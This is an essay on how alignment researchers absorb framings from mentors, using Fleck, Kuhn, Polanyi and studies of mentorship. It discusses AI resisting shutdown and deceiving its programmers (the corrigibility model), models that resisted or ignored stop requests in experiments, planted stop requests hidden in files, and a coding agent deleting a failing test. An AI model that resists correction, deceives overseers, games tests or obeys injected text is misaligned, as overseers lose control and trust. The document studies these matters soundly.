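# Inherited Framings in Alignment Theory: How Mentees Absorb Them and How to Examine Them

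## What a framing is and why alignment theory passes framings on untested

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Alignment theory is the part that uses definitions, proofs and arguments, often about systems more capable than any that exist. Many people learn it from a mentor. Along with the results, they learn how to pose a problem: what to call an agent, what to hold fixed, and what would count as a solution. These ways of posing problems are harder to examine than the results, because they are already in place when the work begins.

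### One question, two framings

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines the question "will the AI let us correct it?" for an agent with a fixed utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For almost any utility function, such an agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues therefore looked for a utility function that would remove that reason.

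In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's ordinary goals determine its payoff. If somebody does, the agent gets a payoff *c* for shutting down, and *c* is hard to choose.

Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and *c* if somebody does, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent could deceive the programmers to cut that chance to one in ten, but the effort would reduce the value of the unpressed outcome to 9. Honesty yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* and deception yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so deception is better when *c* is below 7.75. If the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to nine in ten with the same effort, it will do so when *c* is above 10.25. As manipulation takes less effort, the safe range between these two values narrows to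 10, where the agent is indifferent to the button. These numbers are illustrative, but Soares and colleagues proved the general result that for manipulative actions of this form, there is always a payoff low enough, or high enough, to make them worthwhile. None of the proposals they examined demonstrably met all their requirements.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, starts instead from a trained neural network. In this account, a large language model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to, so how the Assistant reacts to being turned off depends on the characters the model has learned from. Marks and colleagues list comfort with shutdown among the traits that seldom appear in fiction, and they suggest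 adding characters who have it to the training data.

Such stories don't help someone working in the 2015 framing, where the utility function is given and its origin doesn't affect the proof. The threshold on *c* doesn't help someone working in the 2026 framing either, because nobody wrote a *c* into the network. A student using the first framing looks for a theorem or a counterexample, while a student using the second looks for a better training corpus. Each could work for years without producing anything the other would have to address.

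### Framings, claims and the people who hold them

A framing is the set of concepts and assumptions someone uses to pose a problem, and a claim is a statement made within it. For example, "Below some payoff, the agent prefers deception" is a claim whose proof anyone can check, while "The agent maximizes expected utility" is part of the framing. Soares and colleagues state this assumption openly, and a footnote defines the rational agents they have in mind as utility maximizers. But their theorems start from that assumption and therefore cannot support it.

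Researchers can disagree sharply about claims while sharing a framing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) answers the shutdown question more hopefully, arguing that an agent has an incentive to accept correction if it knows its estimate of utility may be wrong. Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty is not enough. Their example is a machine told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The dispute has consequences for design, yet both sides argue in terms of an agent's utility.

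Whether an idea is a framing also depends on who is using it. Marks and colleagues present their model as a hypothesis, with predictions and cases that fit it poorly. A newcomer whose project is to write better AI characters takes the same hypothesis as a starting point.

Three more terms name assumptions that recur in alignment theory. A Cartesian agent, named after Descartes's division of mind from matter, is an agent modelled as separate from its environment, which it interacts with only through inputs and outputs. The three-step model above makes this assumption. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for others to respond, usually over days to months. A singleton is a single agent or decision-making body with no effective rival.

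Fast takeoff and singleton often appear together in one threat model (an account of how an AI system would come to cause a catastrophe), in which one system pulls ahead so quickly that nobody can stop it. Even specialists disagree about threat models, so a mentee who has heard only one mentor's threat model has heard only one side of the debate. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to the standard views was stronger than the interviewers had expected.

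A lineage is a line of researchers linked by mentorship and shared framings. Deference is adopting a view because someone else holds it. People who defer on a claim usually know it, because they have skipped a proof or haven't read about an experiment. But they can defer on a framing without deciding to, by starting on the problem their mentor suggests.

### How people learn and publish alignment theory

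The apprenticeship can be short. The autumn 2026 programme of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, runs for ten weeks in Berkeley and London. Applicants choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Traditionally, they submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end.

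Mentors differ a lot in how much of the research problem they let a fellow define. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, the mentor and fellow choose a project together based on the Center's goals and the fellow's preferences. In a stream on scheming (AI systems deceiving their overseers), the mentors set the high-level direction. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude and invites ideas outside the stated themes.

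In ten weeks, fellows can prove a lemma or run an experiment, but they can hardly find out whether the agenda behind that work was a good one. A funded extension of six to twelve months gives some of them more time. Many fellows stay in the field, and MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni are working in AI alignment, transparency and security.

The surrounding community is small and close. Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a world in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving it. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, and on its offshoot the AI Alignment Forum, where authors must first earn the trust of existing members. Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to the effective altruism movement and the main funder of Transformer, has put more than $205 million since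 January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual machine learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

These researchers have a case. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier, and the forums do host quick, detailed argument that journals rarely offer. The reporting rests on interviews and examples, so it cannot show how often a framing goes unquestioned, but it does show that the outsiders best placed to question one seldom take part in the discussion. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* also describes the field as traditionally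 excluding the public by design.

Peer review could bring in some outsiders, but MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) write in *An alignment journal* that it is fragmented, partly because some kinds of alignment work lack a pool of suitable reviewers. A companion post with the same title describes feedback on informally published research as "extremely uneven and illegible" and says deep expert review is often missing for all but the most popular work.

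MacKinlay and Riedel's remedy is a journal, which is now inviting selected papers. In *The Alignment Journal*, their announcement of its scope, the organisers ask for work that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were deleted, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also want more negative results.

That should improve the checking of claims. The journal could also publish a sharp critique of a framing, but the looser essays in which people usually argue about framings will have a harder time, because it will decline agenda and position pieces that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A reader of MacKinlay and Riedel's first post asked about speculative philosophy and was told that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective criteria. Another reader remarked that the post assumed the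 worldview of the LessWrong alignment community. The organisers answered that they were trying to reach both that community and scientists outside it, and that the wording was mostly "just how we tend to talk", which is how a framing seems to people who hold it.

### Why the feedback is weak

Framings would be hard to test even with better reviewing, for reasons unrelated to institutions. A competent reader can check the proof about *c* in an afternoon, but no similar procedure exists for deciding whether to model future AI as a utility maximizer. People judge that by whether the model leads to designs that work or predictions that come true, and finding out may take years.

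When it does arrive it can be ambiguous. Eight years after the 2015 paper, *Absolutist AI* (2023) described corrigibility research as having reached "something of an impasse", and connected the standard approaches with the belief that advanced agents will maximize expected value. An impasse may mean that the problem is very hard or that it is badly posed. Those who learned the problem in its 2015 form have good reason to settle on the first explanation, and lack of progress can then make the problem look deeper and more worth a student's time. The 2015 formulation is still in use. Nayebi (2026), in a workshop paper, takes a paraphrase of its requirements as the definition of corrigibility. The requirements may have lasted because they are good, but their continued use does not show whether they are.

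### What a test can reach

Framings differ in how far evidence can touch them, and a mentee should know which sort is in play.

Some framings cannot be tested by any experiment. If the utility function can be anything, "the agent maximizes a utility function" fits every possible behaviour, because one can always assign the value 1 to the exact sequence of actions the agent took and 0 to every other. The description may still be a convenient notation, and should be judged by its convenience. It becomes testable only when someone restricts the function, for instance to goals about the distant future.

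Other framings could be tested, but nobody has tested them yet. Events could confirm or rule out a fast takeoff, for example, though perhaps too late to be useful. Another such framing is the assumption that an AI would resist shutdown in situations where letting it run would end in existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the usual argument that self-preservation helps with most goals, so most agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals at once and that an existential catastrophe would wreck many of them. The argument therefore needs further premises about what such agents value and how strongly.

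Existing experiments do not supply those premises. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. But the task involved no serious harm, and the resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply.

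By contrast, resistance to ordinary shutdown requests has now been partly tested. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming and command-line tasks, and observed what the model did next. They ran 63,000 trials on seven models and gave each model a way to verify that the request came from its authorised operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third. The highest rate for a single model on a whole set of tasks was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models verified the request but kept working, and some of those gave unfinished work as the reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that such stated reasons do not establish what caused the behaviour.

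A defender of the 2015 framing can accept all of this, including the high compliance in 2026, because Soares and colleagues expected trouble only from agents with enough autonomy and intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the programmers. A defender of the learned-character framing can point out that compliance depends heavily on the setting and wording. In recorded sessions with real developers, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1% of requests across all six wordings. But a maximizer's compliance would also vary if it drew different conclusions from different messages. The trials test claims made in both framings but do not show which is right.

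In a separate run without the verification tool, Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in the files the agents were reading. The agents were supposed to ignore these requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones; Qwen stopped for none. So whether an AI will let us correct it depends on whether it can tell which requests come from us. The 2015 three-step model leaves this problem out because only the programmers can press the button.

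The learned-character framing can also be tested. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models further on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, as one would expect from the framing. It is less clear what would count as evidence against it. Language models make some very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limited ability of the underlying network, which therefore portrays the character badly. They may well be right, but if defenders can explain every odd behaviour this way, the framing comes closer to being untestable. Marks and colleagues concede that it is often difficult to tell whether a given behaviour supports their model.

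Researchers sometimes test ideas from one framing on the kind of system the other framing describes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes rewriting an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates to it, and the experiments included simple grid worlds and language models. For the language models, the researchers put the rewritten goal into the prompt, and attempts to avoid shutdown fell sharply. The result is encouraging as engineering but is weaker support for the utility framing, because a model that follows a goal described in its prompt may simply be good at following instructions.

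A mentee can also inherit a framing that is correct, or one that is partly wrong but still leads to the right question. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew that programmers could stop and modify any existing system as they liked; the worry that systems might resist came from theory. A student who took up that worry on a mentor's word was working on something that experimenters now measure. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who co-wrote *ShutdownMod*, had earlier proved a theorem about when agents try to prevent their own shutdown. The shutdown trials have not shown whether the same student should also have adopted the fixed utility function.

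## How framings are absorbed in training: Fleck, Kuhn and Polanyi

Three scientifically trained writers of the twentieth century tried to explain how science students absorb a framing along with their first problems. Ludwik Fleck was a microbiologist, Thomas Kuhn trained as a physicist before he became a historian, and Michael Polanyi was a chemist before he became a philosopher. They wrote about blood tests, pendulums and oracles, so applying their ideas to alignment theory is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weakest where the older sciences had experiments whose results could contradict what scientists expected.

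### Fleck: seeing what the group sees

Fleck's *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935) defines a thought collective as a community of people who exchange ideas, whether for one conversation or for several generations. Such a group develops a thought style, a shared readiness to perceive some things and pass over others. Engler, Renn and Schemmel, in *Creating Room for Historical Rationality*, quote his fuller definition of a thought style, in which members also share the problems that interest them, the judgments they find evident and the methods they use.

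Fleck's main case was syphilis, which he diagnosed professionally. Nineteenth-century doctors had several definitions of it. One was "carnal scourge", which also included gonorrhoea and other venereal diseases, and another was a disease that responds to mercury. Suppose mercury makes a patient worse. Two doctors could both observe this accurately and still disagree about what it shows. A doctor using the first definition would conclude that mercury sometimes aggravates the carnal scourge, while a doctor using the second would conclude that the patient doesn't have syphilis.

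Fleck thought that doctors were still constrained in what they could conclude. He distinguished the active elements of a thought style, which the group's history supplies, from the passive ones, which then follow regardless of what anyone wants. If chemists set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16, hydrogen's has to be 1.008. In the shutdown example, describing the AI as an agent with a payoff *c* was an active element. The threshold of 7.75 was passive, since anyone who accepts the description and the numbers will get it.

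According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, people notice the passive elements of their own style and hardly notice the active ones. With a foreign style they do the reverse, so it looks to them like fantasy. That would explain why a theorist can see work on AI characters as storytelling while the people doing that work see the theorist's agent as an invention.

Newcomers acquire the style in steps. They first meet a subject in popular writing, where "it seems that" has become "it is a fact that". Then they read textbooks and do supervised experiments, which Fleck considered equally dogmatic. By the time they are experts, they directly see what their colleagues see. Fleck called this an initiation. But he added, in a passage that Engler and colleagues quote, that other people only open the door and that independent judgment comes from personal experience.

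Experts may not remember how they arrived at a framing. August von Wassermann led the team that developed the blood test for syphilis, and Fleck compared Wassermann's writings from different periods. The direction of the work and the meanings of its central terms had changed over time. Yet fifteen years later, Wassermann remembered working directly toward a goal he had always had. A mentee who asks why an agenda began should therefore read its early drafts as well as listen to the mentor's account.

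Fleck also described how members of a collective deal with contradiction, in what amounts to a series of defences:

- They find the contradiction unthinkable, because the style is already in the meanings of their words. If "rational" means "maximizes expected utility", someone who denies that rational agents do this seems not to know the word.
- They fail to notice what doesn't fit.
- They notice it but treat it as unimportant. For decades physicists knew that Mercury did not move as Newton's mechanics required, and they seldom told the public.
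- They work to show that the exception is compatible with the style after all.
- They observe things that confirm the style, and colleagues vouch for the observations, which later scientists consider illusions.

Fleck went further and said that a thought style almost always exerts "an absolutely compulsive force" on its members' thinking. His own evidence, mainly one long case, does not support that, and the historian Eva Hedfors has questioned his competence in the history of medicine. He also held that thought styles change constantly and that most people belong to several thought collectives, which gives them other perspectives. A more modest version of his view, that people rarely notice their thought style while using it, is more believable.

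### Kuhn: what a scientific community shares

Kuhn read Fleck's book in 1949 and mentioned it in the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Readers complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" for too many things, so in a 1969 postscript he replaced it with "disciplinary matrix" when he meant everything a scientific community shares. He discussed four parts of this matrix. The table shows them for the lineage that developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in Berkeley, and produced *Corrigibility*.

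| Part of the matrix | An example from physics | An example from the *Corrigibility* lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic generalizations (formal laws) | *f* = *ma* | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility |
| Models | Gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls | An AI is an agent with a utility function, acting on an environment separate from itself |
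| Values | Predictions should be accurate and preferably quantitative | A proposal should provably meet a list of stated requirements |
| Exemplars (solved problems that students learn from) | The inclined plane, the pendulum | The agent with a shutdown button |

Formal laws are harder to question than they look because they often serve partly as definitions. Scientists can correct a law bit by bit, but they can only keep or abandon a definition. According to Kuhn, scientists fiercely opposed Ohm's law because accepting it meant changing what "current" and "resistance" meant. The theorem in the table can also play both roles. A theorist may use it to predict what capable AI systems will do and then, when someone describes a system that behaves otherwise, use it to define which systems count as rational. Evidence about how systems behave can refute only the prediction, though the mathematics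 is sound in both uses.

A group draws its analogies from its models, which therefore help determine what it accepts as an explanation and which unsolved problems it considers important. Shared values leave more room for disagreement because people can apply them differently. Einstein and Bohr both wanted consistent theories, but Einstein found the inconsistency in the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to remove it. Two alignment theorists who both demand proofs can likewise disagree about whether an impasse calls for more effort or a new formulation. Kuhn thought such differences were useful because they spread a community's risks.

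Students learn mostly from exemplars. Kuhn noted that science students regularly report understanding a chapter perfectly and then failing to solve the problems at the end. They can't yet see a new problem as like one they have already met. Newton's *f* = *ma* is more a sketch of a law than a law. For a falling body it becomes *mg* = *m*(d²*s*/d*t*²), and for a simple pendulum *mg* sin *θ* = −*ml*(d²*θ*/d*t*²). A student can't work out from *f* = *ma* alone how to get from one form to the other.

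Researchers do the same thing at a higher level. Galileo learned to see that a ball rolling down one slope and up another is like a pendulum. Huygens then solved the problem of a pendulum with an extended body by imagining it as many point-sized pendulums joined by bonds that he could release. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. All three solutions use the principle that actual descent equals potential ascent, but those words are useless to someone who can't yet recognise a "potential ascent" in a tank of water.

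Kuhn concluded that students learn these likenesses without learning a rule for them. He thought that if someone asks "Similar with respect to what?", we should resist the temptation to supply a full set of criteria.

Suppose two alignment students hear about an AI coding agent that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program. One, who trained on the shutdown button problem, sees an agent tampering with the signal that determines its payoff, and asks what payoff the agent gave up by doing so. The other, who trained on AI characters, sees the model playing a careless programmer, and asks where such programmers appear in its training text. Each has a promising research question within a minute, without consulting a rule or choosing between framings.

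Kuhn supported this account with classroom experience and historical cases, not with experiments on students. He said that these ways of seeing are shared and tested by a group, rather than private intuitions, and that they are open to analysis. A mentee can therefore hope to work out what they have learned from the shutdown button, even if no list of rules will capture all of it.

### Polanyi: what the mentor cannot tell

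Mentors pass on some things they aren't aware of. Polanyi writes in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master doesn't explicitly know (passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*). The apprentice has to imitate uncritically to some extent, because nobody can state those rules for the apprentice to examine first.

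Polanyi's explanation is that we can describe what we attend to directly, but often not what we rely on while attending to something else. He thought that focusing on one of the details we rely on in isolation destroys its meaning. Research depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he argued that no rules explain how someone finds a good idea to start an inquiry, and that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting the result.

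A mentor might read a student's proposals and say of most of them, "That isn't the hard part of the problem." After twenty proposals the student can predict this response, though perhaps neither of them can explain what makes a part hard. The student has learned something about the mentor's judgment, but that is knowledge about alignment only if the mentor is right, and the student can't find that out by imitation. An apprentice violin maker faces the same difficulty in principle, but can test the master's judgment by listening to the violins.

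Polanyi also asked why such beliefs last. His main example in *The Stability Of Beliefs* (1952) came from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande of central Africa, who put questions to an oracle by giving poison to a chicken. If the oracle answered yes and then no to the same question, the Azande had at least eight explanations ready, for instance that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo.

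Polanyi identified three things that protect a framework from objections. The first is circularity, in which people answer each objection by relying on the rest of the framework, which nobody is questioning at that moment. The second is a reserve of extra explanations that people can use to answer objections. The third, which he called suppressed nucleation, is that a rival idea needs many supporting facts before it makes sense, but people who lack the idea discard those facts one at a time.

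Of the three, suppressed nucleation is the easiest for a mentee to miss, because their framing doesn't seem to be challenged. Someone who knows only the utility framing may read that an AI's compliance depends on the wording of a request, and treat this as a quirk of current models. A month later, they may read that training on stories changed an AI's traits, and treat that as a quirk too. Someone who already had the idea of a learned character would see the two findings as supporting each other.

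Polanyi accepted science and rejected the oracle, but he thought people maintain their belief in both by much the same mental operations. So a mentee cannot reject a framing just because its defenders have an answer to every objection.

### Feynman diagrams: a tool that changed as it travelled

David Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces how one inherited tool spread through physics. In 1948 Richard Feynman presented a way to organise long calculations about electrons and light by drawing simple line diagrams. His audience was mostly baffled. Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method from Feynman in person, published a systematic guide to it and taught it to other young physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They took jobs elsewhere and taught the method to their own students.

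Kaiser found that the published instructions were seldom enough. The diagrams spread largely through people who had worked alongside someone who already used them, much as Polanyi would have expected. They also changed as they spread. Physicists in different departments drew them differently, used them for different calculations and disagreed about what they depicted. Feynman regarded them as pictures of particles moving through space and time, whereas Dyson treated them mainly as a way to keep track of the terms in an equation. At Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew used them in a programme meant to replace the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

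Students can therefore adopt part of a framing without the rest, as Chew's group did when it kept the diagrams and dropped the theory behind them. An alignment student could likewise keep asking what an agent gains by manipulating its overseers while doubting that any real system has a fixed utility function. Physicists who used the diagrams carelessly would eventually get a wrong number, and could find the error by repeating the calculation another way or comparing the result with an experiment. But alignment students have no comparable check on whether their changes to a framing improve it.

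### The case for narrow training, and Popper's objection

Kuhn thought that scientists should learn this way. In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963), he described scientific education as a fairly dogmatic initiation into a tradition that students are in no position to evaluate, and argued that this benefits research. Scientists who take the foundations for granted can work on problems too detailed and difficult for anyone still arguing about first principles. They also form precise expectations, without which they would not notice anomalies. "The Essential Tension" (1959) adds that a successful scientist needs to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast, and that new ideas mostly come from people with deep training in the old ones.

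A supervisor in the utility-maximizer lineage could similarly argue that students who accept the definition of an agent may find out exactly where it breaks, but will prove nothing if they spend ten weeks deciding what an agent is. *Corrigibility* reached its negative results by taking the utility framing seriously and pushing it until it failed.

Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories, found this alarming. He chaired the session on Kuhn's work at a colloquium at Bedford College, London (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*), and his reply, "Normal Science and its Dangers", appeared in the 1970 volume of papers. Popper agreed that Kuhn's "normal" scientists exist, but he felt sorry for them because he thought their teachers had taught them badly, giving them a technique they could apply without asking why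 it worked. He considered this a danger to science and said that all university teaching should encourage critical thinking.

Popper and Kuhn disagreed less than this suggests. Popper allowed that some dogmatism is useful, because people who give up a theory at the first criticism never discover its strengths. Kuhn valued narrow training partly because it eventually exposes a theory's failures.

Kuhn's defence of narrow training therefore depends on failures that scientists can recognise. He was also defending it in mature sciences, where nearly everyone works from the same foundations. Alignment theory meets neither condition, because its feedback is weak and its lineages are rivals. A student trained narrowly in one lineage gets the restricted view Kuhn recommended, with much less of the correction that was his reason for recommending it. Popper's objection is therefore stronger here than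 it was against physics. Students still need a framing, since without one they would have nothing to criticise, but the objection is a reason to teach them early what their framing assumes.

### Whether people can compare rival framings

Such teaching would be pointless if rival framings were incommensurable in the strongest sense, so that nobody could state one in another's terms or weigh them against each other. Fleck came close to this view when he wrote that if two people belong to different thought collectives, a thought that one accepts and the other rejects is not the same thought. Kuhn's early talk of scientists living in different worlds encouraged similar readings, though he took some care to explain it in his postscript.

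Donald Davidson attacked the idea in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He argued that we can recognise noises as a language only if we can interpret many of them, and that we can interpret them only by assuming that the speakers share most of our beliefs. On this view, we could never have grounds to identify a completely untranslatable scheme. He also pointed out that Kuhn describes the supposedly inaccessible past very well in modern English.

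Kuhn answered in "Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability" (1983) that Davidson had confused translating a language with learning it. A historian can learn what eighteenth-century chemists meant by "phlogiston", the substance they thought burning bodies gave off, without finding a modern phrase that can replace it in every sentence. The difficulty in translation is also limited to a small cluster of terms that people have to learn together. Both sides share the rest of the vocabulary, so they can still compare theories.

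Kuhn's later position fits the two framings of shutdown. "Goal" and "preference" are hard to translate between them, because in the utility framing they refer to a function that ranks every outcome, while in the character framing they describe a personality that may waver. But both sides can read the same log and agree that an agent received a request to stop and kept working. They can also agree on what each side predicted, if it committed to a prediction beforehand. Mentees who find a rival lineage unintelligible have usually tried to translate it word by word, when they needed to work through a few of its exemplars as its own students do.

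### Selection: people who already fit

So far I have explained agreement by how training changes people. The members of a lineage could also end up agreeing without anyone changing their mind, because people choose mentors whose views they like, mentors choose students who seem promising to them, and those who don't fit leave.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, uses two imaginary newcomers to illustrate why some researchers leave. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, decides she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He produces small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress,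 so he has good reason to stay. If this happens often, the researchers who remain will be those whose framing let them produce results, whether or not it addressed the real difficulty.

Wentworth's example assumes that Alice judged her problem correctly and that Bob's results don't matter much. One critic replied that the known theoretical objections rule out neither approach, and that people like Alice may stop at the first apparent obstacle. But the selection effect doesn't depend on who is right. Even if Alice gave up too early, her field lost someone who doubted it and kept someone who didn't. The example shows how selection could work but provides no evidence of how often it does.

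Here is an invented example of how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 people apply to work with a mentor, and 40 of them already lean towards the mentor's framing. The mentor accepts 20 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. A year later, 16 of the 20 are still in the field, along with 4 of the 10. The share who lean towards the mentor's framing has risen from 40% of applicants to 80% of those still in the field, without anyone changing their mind.

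Someone who met only the final 20 would probably credit the mentor's teaching. Separating the two explanations would require recording what applicants believed before they applied. The difference matters to a programme because teaching rival framings does little to correct an imbalance caused by admissions and departures. It also matters to mentees trying to trace their own assumptions. Those who chose a mentor because the mentor's view of the problem seemed obviously right already had the framing when they arrived, and should look for its source in what they read before they applied.

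## How strongly mentors and dominant scientists shape a field: the evidence

Training and selection can both produce agreement within a lineage. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which a scientist gained or lost a mentor or leading colleague for reasons unrelated to the scientist's own views. A few economists and sociologists have found such cases, mostly in the life sciences, where papers, grants and careers are well documented.

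### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Earlier tests had found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of Planck's claim that applies to ordinary research. They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

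To see what happened next, Azoulay and colleagues had to define each scientist's field. One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. In his last five years he was last author, the position that usually marks the head of the laboratory, on 12 papers. For each paper, an algorithm in the biomedical database PubMed found other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. It found 72 for his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, which together made up one narrow subfield. The algorithm does not use citations or coauthorship, so a subfield could include people who had never met him. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total.

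Subfields grow and fade anyway, so a decline after a scientist's death doesn't by itself show that the death caused it. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues took papers from the same journal and year whose last authors were elite scientists who had not died. They matched these papers on number of authors, citations and the scientist's age, then built subfields around them in the same way, which gave 31,142 control subfields. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C, also published in *Science* in 1998.

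They then estimated, in simplified form:

expected papers per year = exp(*β*₁ × After + *β*₂ × After × Died + controls)

"After" switches from 0 to 1 in the year after the death, and each control subfield uses the date of the death it is matched to. "Died" is 1 only for subfields whose star died. The model also adjusts for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its fixed characteristics. The effect of the death is *β*₂, which converts to a percentage as 100 × (e^*β*₂ − 1).

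Papers by people who had written with the star fell by 20.7% (*β*₂ = −0.232), while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% (*β*₂ = 0.082). Neither count includes the star's own papers. Collaborators had been writing about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers, their output would drop from 11 to about 9 while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The estimated overall growth of 5.2% was small enough to be due to chance. The change in who wrote the papers was clearer, and it grew over the following years.

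The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers were not necessarily young. Their papers were also unusually highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number outside the top quarter showed no clear rise.

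The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it did not rise. This is the closest thing to a change of framing that Azoulay and colleagues measured. But a citation index designed to detect work that displaces its predecessors showed no sign of a radical break, so the newcomers' ideas did not necessarily contradict the accepted answers.

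### What had kept the outsiders away

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the stars had been blocking their competitors' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals.

The star's eminence mattered more. After the deaths of stars with above-median citations, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13%. After the deaths of less-cited stars, it rose by about 4%, which could be chance. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. That is plausible, but they studied publication records and did not ask any outsiders why they had stayed away.

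Some subfields stayed closed to outsiders after the star's death. Among subfields that lost the most eminent stars, papers by outsiders rose by about 22% where the existing articles were relatively varied, but by only 7% where they closely resembled one another. Outsiders also entered less where authors mostly wrote with each other or cited work from within the subfield, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Papers by outsiders did not detectably rise where the star's collaborators had recently sat on grant panels, but rose by about 14% elsewhere. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ from others in many ways.

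The main result is strong evidence that a leading scientist's presence affects who works on a subject. Before their stars died, the subfields had been developing much like the controls, and the pattern also holds when only sudden deaths are counted. Most of the effect comes from scientists who died relatively young.

The evidence is much weaker on whether the change was good for science. The newcomers did not write more papers in total, so they were probably working less on something else. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions and note that keeping outsiders away might help a new field build on shared assumptions, much as Kuhn argued that narrow training does. The fall in collaborators' papers is also hard to interpret, because the collaborators may have lost either a source of ideas or a colleague who brought in grants and finished manuscripts.

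### Students who leave their mentor's topics

Dominant scientists also influence the students they train, but this is harder to study because talented students seek out successful mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who went on to win a scientific prize with mentors whose records before the prize were similar on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. They then compared the mentors' students, including a prizewinner's students only if they had graduated before the prize. Mentors with similar visible records should attract equally good students, and the two groups of students did get their first jobs at similarly ranked universities.

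Students of future prizewinners had about twice the odds of winning a prize themselves. They had fewer citations than the comparison group for about the first ten years and more after that.

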